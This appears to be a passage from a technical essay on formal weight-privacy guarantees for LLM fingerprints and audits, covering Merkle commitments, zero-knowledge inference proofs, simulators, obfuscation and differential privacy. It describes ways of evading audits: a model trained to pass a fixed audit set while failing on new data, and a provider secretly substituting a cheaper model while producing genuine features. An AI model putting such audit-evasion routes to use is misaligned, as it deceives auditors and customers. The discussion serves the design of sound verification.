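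Each fingerprint also comes with a record that includes the model's hidden dimension and number of layers. An owner who considers these secret would have to remove them before publishing anything.

### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that its statement is true, so what a checker learns depends on the statement. Xu and Sheng propose that an owner prove she computed her hash correctly from her private weights. The proof would hide the weights, but the hash is part of the statement, so readers could still use it to identify the model's family and estimate the vector.

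A series of proofs can gradually disclose a secret, even if each proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. Suppose an owner commits to her fingerprint and proves that it lies within a certain distance of a public reference vector. That proof reveals one fact, but checkers who can choose the distance and the reference vector can ask the same questions as the stranger who sent vectors to the matching service. The owner's failure to produce a proof may also be informative, because she can't prove a false statement. After 1,040 requests, the checkers could know a fingerprint of 64 numbers almost exactly.

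A zkLLM proof shows that the model under a certain commitment gave a certain answer to a prompt. The checker learns the answer and which commitment it belongs to, but she doesn't see any weights or activations. The proof therefore adds almost nothing to what a query would have told her, which is the guarantee in the output claim. The answers themselves can still leak weights, since enough complete logits expose the last layer. The checker normally also needs to know the architecture, because it determines which calculation the provider has to prove.

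These proofs take a lot of computation because the provider has to do cryptographic work for every elementary step of the model's computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* puts the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. It measured 388.3 seconds per proof for zkLLM, so proving the answers to 5,000 prompts would take about 22 days on one graphics card. An auditor might accept that, but a customer would not wait more than six minutes for each reply. The paper's comparison doesn't include newer systems such as zkGPT (2025), so it doesn't show the lowest overhead available in late 2026.

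Developers can also prove statements about training. According to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, a system called VFT proves that a released model came from a declared training process. It takes 16.8 seconds per training step and produces proofs of 4 to 6 MB.

### A binding commitment to a false value

Because a root doesn't show where the vectors came from, the auditor could invent all 5,000 of them and every opening would still match.

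A zero-knowledge proof has a similar limit, because it establishes only the statement someone chose to prove. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* examines schemes in which a provider proves that a secret model is accurate or fair. Most security definitions for such schemes cover only the model's behaviour on a fixed set of audit data. The researchers exploited this gap by designing training data for a model that passed its audit but scored below 30% on new data.

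They did this without breaking the proof system. The certified statement was true, but customers care about how the model behaves on their own data. The researchers propose stricter definitions and a general protocol, and they prove that the protocol meets the definitions.

Fresh test data would expose a model like this quickly. Suppose the auditor draws 20 new examples after the provider commits to the model. A model that is right 30% of the time has about a one in 600 million chance of getting at least 19 of them right.

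The feature protocol has a related gap. Each leaf includes hashes of the prompt and the answer, but these don't prove that the features came from processing that text. A provider could answer customers with a model that is cheaper to run and use the advertised one alongside it to produce genuine features. In one test, this took 97% as much time as honest service, so the provider would save little. The protocol's security against this trick depends on that running time, which might be lower on different hardware.

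To verify that a fingerprint is genuine, someone has to show that the committed vectors came from the model. If the public API returns the same data, a checker can repeat the queries. Otherwise, the provider could run the model on secure hardware that signs its outputs, or prove in zero knowledge that the vector in a given leaf is the committed model's answer to a given prompt. For the zero-knowledge proof, the auditor would have to give the provider the salt for each leaf being proved, but the checker would see neither the weights nor the vectors. At zkLLM's measured speed, proving the model's computation for 300 randomly chosen leaves would take about 32 hours, plus the time to prove that each answer matches its leaf.

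## What a formal weight-privacy claim would require

Nobody can prove the output claim until a definition settles which queries count and what "nothing beyond what queries reveal" means.

Cryptographers make such comparisons with a *simulator*, an algorithm that imitates what an observer sees, using only the information she is allowed to have. If nobody can tell the imitation from the original, the observer learned nothing from the original that she couldn't have produced herself. Lindell (2017) explains in *How To Simulate It* that this idea underlies the standard definitions of secure encryption, zero-knowledge proofs and joint computation on secret data.

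### The definition

A publication is private relative to queries if, for every efficient observer A, there is an efficient simulator S such that, for all weights W, all prior knowledge z and every efficient test D,

| Pr[D(z, View(A, W, z)) = 1] − Pr[D(z, S(z; API_W, q)) = 1] | ≤ ν(λ)

View(A, W, z) is everything A receives when the model has weights W. It includes the fingerprint, the Merkle root, any openings she asks for and any proofs. The input z is what she knew beforehand, such as the architecture. The simulator also gets z and can send up to q queries to API_W, the reference interface of the model with weights W. The simulator is not given the weights or the auditor's records.

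D is a test that takes either a real view or an imitation and outputs 1 or 0. The difference between the two probabilities measures how well D distinguishes real views from imitations. As in the hiding game, ν is negligible and λ is the length of a salt in bits.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters because it requires one simulator to work for all weights. If each model could have its own simulator, that simulator could have the model's weights written into its code, and every publication would pass, even the weights themselves. The test D comes after the weights in the definition, so it may depend on them. This means that even the owner, who has the weights, must be unable to tell the auditor's publication from an imitation.

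Suppose the publication includes the sum of one neuron's incoming weights. In the earlier example, the neuron's weights were 2 and −1, which add up to 1. After the owner rescaled it, they were 4 and −2, which add up to 2. Both networks answer every query identically, so the simulator's output can't depend on which one the owner has, and it will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. A publication can therefore pass only if it looks the same for all models that give the same answers.

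Passing doesn't mean the weights are secret. In the earlier example of a model with a single weight, an auditor could publish that weight and still pass, because the simulator can get it with one query.

### What the claim has to specify

The claim must date the reference interface and list what it returns, because "the public API" might mean text alone or log-probabilities with logit bias. The claim must also name the model version. If the provider has retired that version, nobody can send it the simulator's queries.

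The query budget q matters just as much. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 20 million queries to extract ada's last layer. If q were 20 million, an auditor could run their attack, publish the resulting matrix and still pass the test, because the simulator could run the attack too. Publishing the same matrix would fail the test if q were 1,000.

Observers may know the architecture, have the open base model from which the owner trained hers, or hold fingerprints of earlier versions. The definition accounts for this knowledge by giving z to everyone. It also covers repeated releases, because z can include everything the auditor published before. The budgets and errors are summed across releases, so if an auditor publishes a fingerprint of 5,000 answers every week for a year, the simulator needs 260,000 queries to imitate the whole series.

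A formal claim also has to specify who chooses the prompts. If the observer can choose them and the auditor has better access to the model than the public, the observer can use the auditor to get that access. If the owner chooses them using the weights, the prompts may carry information about the weights.

The claim should replace "efficient" with numbers, such as a limit on how many hashes an observer can compute. It should also either exclude side channels or add them to the observer's view. If it includes timing, for example, the simulator would also have to imitate a log of how long each answer took.

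### A proof for fingerprints made of public answers

A weight-privacy claim is easy to prove in one case. Suppose an auditor takes n prompts from a public list written before the model existed. She sends each prompt once through the public API and uses a fast public program to compute a fingerprint F from the answers. She then puts the answers in a salted Merkle tree, publishes F and the root, and opens any leaves a checker asks for.

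With q = n, the simulator can repeat the auditor's steps. It sends the n prompts, computes F, picks new salts, builds the tree and opens the requested leaves. If the model samples its answers, the simulator's answers may differ from the auditor's, but they come from the same distribution. The difference in the formula is therefore 0, even for a test with unlimited computing power.

This proof doesn't use the salts. It would also hold for an unsalted root, because an observer who guesses a leaf's content learns only an answer she could have requested. Salts matter when the simulator has fewer queries than the auditor used.

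Suppose the auditor publishes only the root and never opens a leaf. The simulator then needs no queries. It fills all n leaves with zeros, adds random salts and outputs the resulting root. A test with access to the weights may be able to compute every true answer, but it can't check a leaf without the salt.

In the random-oracle model, *Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2025) shows that an observer's chance of finding a salt is at most the number of her guesses divided by the number of possible salts, even if she sees every hash in the tree. Having many leaves doesn't help her, because each leaf hash includes the leaf's position, so each guess tests only one leaf. With 256-bit salts and 2⁸⁰ guesses, her chance is at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶, or about 10⁻⁵³.

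Commitments that hide their contents even from observers with unlimited computing power allow a proof without random oracles. *ELSA* (2018) shows that if the distributions of commitments to any two messages differ by at most ε, a hash tree over L such commitments hides the messages with an error of at most L · ε. For Pedersen commitments, ε is 0, so the error is also 0.

Most audits fall between these two cases. Suppose the auditor has 5,000 answers, computes F from the first 100 and announces in advance that she will open leaves 1 to 300. The simulator needs 300 queries and can put zeros in the other 4,700 leaves.

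### When a checker chooses leaves after seeing the root

If the auditor knows in advance which leaves she will have to open, she can alter the others without being caught. Spot checks therefore work only if somebody picks the leaves after she has published the root. This is a problem for a simulator with fewer than n queries, because it must produce the root before it knows which leaves need real answers. If the checker asks for a leaf that contains zeros, the simulator can still query the API for the true answer, but it can't open the leaf to that answer because the tree is binding.

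A public lottery solves the problem because the definition compares finished records and the lottery doesn't depend on the root. The simulator can draw 300 leaf numbers first, send those 300 prompts and put zeros everywhere else. It then writes the record in the usual order, so no reader can tell that the draw came first.

This trick fails if the checker uses the commitments themselves to choose what to open. Bellare, Dowsley and colleagues construct such an attack in *Standard Security Does Not Imply Security Against Selective-Opening*. For example, the observer receives 150 pairs of separate commitments. She hashes all 300 together to get 150 bits, and each bit determines which commitment in one pair she asks to open. She then outputs the commitments and the random strings from the openings.

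To imitate this, the simulator could choose the 150 openings first, learn those messages and then build the commitments, but the hash of the commitments would match its choice with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁵⁰. If it instead built the commitments first and let the hash determine the openings, it would have to open commitments to messages it didn't know when it made them. Bellare and colleagues prove that no non-interactive scheme that is both hiding and binding satisfies the simulation definition, assuming only that collision-resistant hash functions exist. The result covers Pedersen commitments and holds even if the messages are independent random strings.

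The attack doesn't recover any unopened message, but it gives the observer a record that she couldn't have fabricated, because the choice of openings visibly depends on the commitments. Such a record seems unlikely to help anyone learn a model's weights.

There are several ways around the theorem. The simplest is to set q = n, so that the simulator knows every answer before it builds the tree. The proof can also let the simulator decide what the random oracle returns. The simulator then publishes random strings as leaf hashes, waits for the checker to choose which leaves to open, queries the API for those answers, and defines the hash of each answer and its salt to be the string it has already published. Bellare and colleagues note that a salted hash is secure in this *programmable* random-oracle model but not in a version where the simulator cannot set the oracle's outputs. Nobody can program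 SHA-3 this way, so this proof relies on a less realistic assumption than one that only assumes random outputs.

Interaction between the auditor and the checker also helps. In *Possibility and impossibility results for selective decommitments*, Hofheinz (2008) constructs an interactive commitment scheme that meets the simulation definition. He also considers the weaker goal of preventing an observer from distinguishing the unopened messages from random ones. Any scheme that hides its contents from observers with unlimited computing power achieves this.

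The hiding game in *Multiple Concurrent Proposers* is another weaker standard. The observer chooses two lists of values, receives the root of one of them, and may open only positions where the lists agree. She then has to guess which list is in the tree. This may be enough for an owner who cares only about hiding the contents of the unopened leaves.

### What fails when a condition is missing

The table removes one condition of the proof at a time.

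| Missing condition | Step that fails | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The public API returns what the auditor received | The simulator gets text instead of logits and can't compute F | Compute F from sampled text |
| The prompts don't depend on the weights | The simulator can't produce the prompts | Use prompts that were already public |
| The public can still query the same model | The simulator gets answers from another model | Limit the claim to the period when the model was available |
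| q covers every answer the publication uses | The simulator runs out of queries | Raise q, or publish less |
| F is quick to compute from the answers | The simulator is no longer efficient | Use simple statistics such as counts |
| Each leaf has a secret salt | D recomputes the root from the true answers and detects the zeros | Add salts, or set q = n |
| The auditor picks new salts for every release | D takes the salt from an earlier opening and detects the zeros | Never reuse a salt |
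| Openings contain only API answers | The simulator can't obtain activations or weights | Replace the openings with zero-knowledge proofs |

More queries can sometimes make up for worse access, but not completely. If the auditor publishes probabilities and the API returns only text, the simulator can estimate the probabilities from repeated samples. However, a test with access to the weights would detect the slight differences between these estimates and the exact values.

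The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* violates the last condition in the table because it opens activations. Adaptive prompts do not undermine the privacy claim if the auditor chooses each prompt by applying a public rule to the earlier answers, because the simulator can apply the same rule.

### Proofs about an API's answers

An auditor might want to prove something about her secret records without revealing them. For example, she might know a prompt that makes the model give dangerous instructions and want to prove this to a regulator without disclosing the prompt. If the provider cooperates, it can prove in zero knowledge what its committed weights compute. An auditor without the weights must treat the API as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings neither she nor the regulator can inspect.

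Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no general method exists for such statements. They consider a table with 2ᵐ rows and m columns of random bits, which an oracle reveals one at a time. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is that row's number. Anyone who reads a bit has to tell the oracle which row it is in.

A dishonest prover can pick any row and behave exactly as if the oracle had returned zeros there. The verifier can catch her only by asking the oracle about that row. A protocol that catches cheats must therefore lead the verifier to the row, and in an honest run this reveals the secret. The theorem holds even if the verifier has much more time than it would need to check the claim directly. It also rules out *witness hiding*, a weaker form of privacy in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but can't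 recover a complete one.

In the example of the dangerous prompt, the regulator would likewise have to send the prompt to the API. But the theorem is about random tables. A language model's answers have much more structure, so a special method might exist for some statements about them.

Signatures solve the problem in general. If the provider signs each pair of prompt and answer, the auditor can prove in zero knowledge that she has a validly signed pair with the property she claims. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every such computation if collision-resistant hash functions exist. The provider still sees the prompts, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine answers, because it could secretly switch to a cheaper model and sign that model's answers.

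### Why the impossibility of obfuscation is not an obstacle

The same baseline appears in research on *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that people can run it but can't understand it. An obfuscator is a *virtual black box* if anything one can efficiently compute from the rewritten program, one could also compute by querying the original. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, write this condition as

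| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1] | ≤ α(|C|)

O(C) is the obfuscated version of program C, S^C is a simulator that can query C, and α is negligible. Apart from its query access, the simulator receives only the program's size, written 1^|C|. The baseline is the same as for a private publication, but the simulator's task is easier. A outputs a single bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the program, and the simulator only has to output 1 about as often as A does, rather than imitate everything A receives.

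Barak and colleagues chose this weak condition to make their impossibility result as strong as possible. Obfuscators can't meet the stricter condition in general, because someone who has O(C) can output it, while a simulator can't produce a working copy of a function that is hard to learn from queries.

The theorem is that no obfuscator can meet even the weak condition for all programs. Suppose program P contains two secret 128-bit strings, α and β, and returns β if its input is α and 0 otherwise. Program T takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has both programs can run T on P and get 1, however unreadable the code is.

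Someone who can only send queries doesn't have P's code to give to T. To get anything but 0 from P, she has to guess α, and a billion guesses succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. She can't tell P from a program that always returns 0, while someone with the code can tell at once. Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one. They also extend the result to obfuscated programs that are only approximately correct and, under common cryptographic assumptions, to *threshold circuits* of constant depth, which resemble shallow neural networks.

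The attack works because an obfuscated program has to run on every input, including one that contains its own code, whereas a fingerprint doesn't have to run. If an auditor sends 5,000 public prompts to P, she will almost certainly get 5,000 zeros, and a simulator with 5,000 queries will get the same. Her fingerprint therefore satisfies the definition, although it can't distinguish P from a similar program with a different α.

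The theorem would be relevant if an owner published, as a fingerprint, something that could answer new prompts, such as a compressed copy of her model. No general method could guarantee that the copy reveals only what queries do. Some functions are exceptions. Barak and colleagues point out that any function that can be learned exactly from queries is trivial to obfuscate, because a copy of it reveals nothing that queries don't.

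Virtual black-box obfuscation is even harder to achieve when the attacker has prior knowledge. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) states a version of the definition that gives the attacker and the simulator the same extra information. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that no pseudorandom function can be obfuscated under this version if a weaker kind of obfuscation, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, exists. This is true even when the extra information doesn't depend on the particular function being obfuscated. The simple proof for fingerprints avoids this problem when q = n, because the real view and the imitation have the same distribution whatever the observer already knows.

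### Hiding differences between models

An owner may want a stronger guarantee, defined without reference to queries. By analogy with the hiding game, she could require that nobody can tell from the publication which of two models it came from. No working fingerprint can satisfy this, because a fingerprint's purpose is to tell models apart. If a matching test accepts 95% of genuine models and 5% of impostors, an observer can run it to win the game efficiently and far more often than chance.

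One could apply the requirement only to pairs of models that give identical answers. Indistinguishability obfuscation gives the same kind of guarantee for programs, since it hides which of two equivalent programs of the same size was obfuscated. A fingerprint computed from answers to fixed prompts meets this requirement automatically. It hides the order and scale of the neurons, but this protects very little.

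*Differential privacy* offers a compromise because its guarantee comes in degrees. Applied to weights, it requires that for any two neighbouring models W and W′ and any set E of possible publications,

Pr[F(W) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(W′) ∈ E]

F(W) is the publication for weights W. A small ε means both models produce any given publication almost equally often. The auditor achieves this by adding random noise.

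The guarantee depends on which models count as neighbours. If every pair does, it again conflicts with identification. Bruckner's test, which wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors, would need an ε of at least ln(92.7/7.3), or about 2.5. More generally, an observer who starts with N equally likely models picks the right one with a probability of at most e^ε/N. For 1,024 models and an ε of 1, this is 0.27%. Identifying 95% of them requires an ε of at least 6.9, which allows some publications to be nearly 1,000 times as likely under one model as under another.

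The auditor could instead count two models as neighbours only if their weights differ by less than some small distance. The guarantee then weakens with distance. If ε is 0.1, the probabilities for neighbours differ by a factor of at most 1.11, but for models 100 such steps apart the factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Such a fingerprint could distinguish unrelated models while hiding small updates, so it would be useless for detecting slight tampering, the purpose of the prompts Hu and colleagues designed. The auditor would also have to prove a limit on how much a small change in the weights can alter an answer, and for deep networks such limits are usually very loose.

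Developers also use differential privacy in training to protect the training records. The guarantee doesn't require the weights to stay secret, so a developer could publish every weight of a model trained this way without violating it.

### Listing or counting what gets out

Another approach is to specify what the publication discloses, which cryptographers do with a *leakage function* L. The simulator gets L(W) instead of access to the API and has to imitate everything else. For an audit, L(W) might consist of the hidden dimension, the fingerprint and 300 opened answers. The publisher must therefore name every item that gets out, but the items aren't necessarily harmless, since any publication passes if L(W) is the complete set of weights.

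*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proves a claim of this kind. Its protocols convince a verifier that a retrained model differs from its base model only in a permitted way, for instance by no more than a certain total distance. To prove that this check reveals nothing else, Shang, Yu and Chen build a simulator that commits to random values within the permitted range and imitates the protocol's smaller proofs. They then replace the real parts of the transcript with imitations one at a time and argue that nobody can notice any single replacement.

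The permitted fact can still be informative. Suppose the base model's weights are public and the limit on the distance is 0.001. Anyone who verifies the proof then learns that each secret weight is within 0.001 of a known number, even though the proof is zero-knowledge.

A publisher could also promise that I(W;F), the mutual information between the weights and the fingerprint, is at most b bits. This promise holds against unlimited computing power but limits only the average disclosure. A publisher who released all 112 billion bits of a 7-billion-parameter model with a probability of one in a billion would disclose about 112 bits on average. Limiting the publication to b bits is safer because the publication then can't increase anyone's chance of guessing a secret by more than a factor of 2ᵇ, although it could still reveal all of a secret shorter than itself.

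### From a relative claim to private weights

To conclude that the weights stay private, an owner also needs a statement about the API, namely that no efficient attacker who sends at most Q queries can recover the weights, except with a very small probability. She has to define recovery, which might mean obtaining the last layer up to **G**, or a copy that is (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to the model.

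Together, the two statements limit how much the publication can help an attacker. Suppose an attacker could recover the weights from the publication and Q − q queries of her own. She could run the simulator instead of reading the publication, which takes q queries. The attack would still work with almost the same probability, because otherwise a test given the weights could distinguish the simulator's output from the publication by checking whether the attack succeeds. She would have recovered the weights with Q queries in total, which the second statement rules out. If Q is a million and q is 5,000, the owner is still protected against attackers who read the publication and send up to 995,000 queries.

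The second statement is much harder to establish. It was false for ada's last layer when Q was 20 million. Nobody has published an attack or a proof of security for the earlier layers of a transformer, so an owner would have to present the statement as an assumption.

### A claim in exact words

An auditor who used only sampled text could make the following claim about a model M:

The auditor took 5,000 prompts from list L, which was public before the provider trained M, and sent each once through the public API, which returned only sampled text. She publishes a fingerprint F, which the public program f computes from the answers in under a minute, and a Merkle root over the answers with a new, secret 256-bit salt in each leaf. A public lottery held after publication selects 300 leaves, the only ones she opens. While M remains available, an efficient simulator that sends 5,000 queries to the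 same API can produce a record with exactly the same distribution as everything she publishes. A second efficient simulator, which receives only F and the 300 opened answers and sends no queries, can also imitate her record. If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, a test that computes at most 2⁸⁰ hashes can tell this imitation from the original with an advantage of at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶. These statements cover one release and exclude side channels, and they don't limit what the 5,000 answers, the fingerprint or further queries reveal about the weights.

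The second simulator matters if the provider later withdraws M or restricts the API. Nobody can then request the unopened answers any more, and they stay hidden except for what F reveals about them.

| Definition | What it would assure an owner | What it would not assure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with q queries | The publication saves an attacker at most q queries | That q queries reveal little |
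| Simulation with a leakage function | Only the listed items get out | That the listed items are harmless |
| Mutual information of at most b bits | Observers learn at most b bits on average, whatever their computing power | Which bits they learn, or that no single release is much worse |
| Same publication for models with the same answers | The order and scale of the neurons stay hidden | That nobody can build an equivalent copy |
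| Differential privacy for all pairs of models, with a small ε | Observers can barely tell her model from any other | That the fingerprint can identify it |
| Differential privacy for similar models only | Small updates stay hidden | That the model's identity stays hidden |
| Virtual black-box obfuscation | A copy that anyone can run settles no yes-or-no question about the model that queries couldn't settle | That such a copy exists for her model |
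| Simulation with q queries, plus a limit on what Q queries can recover | Attackers can't recover the weights with the publication and Q − q queries | Anything, if the assumed limit is false |
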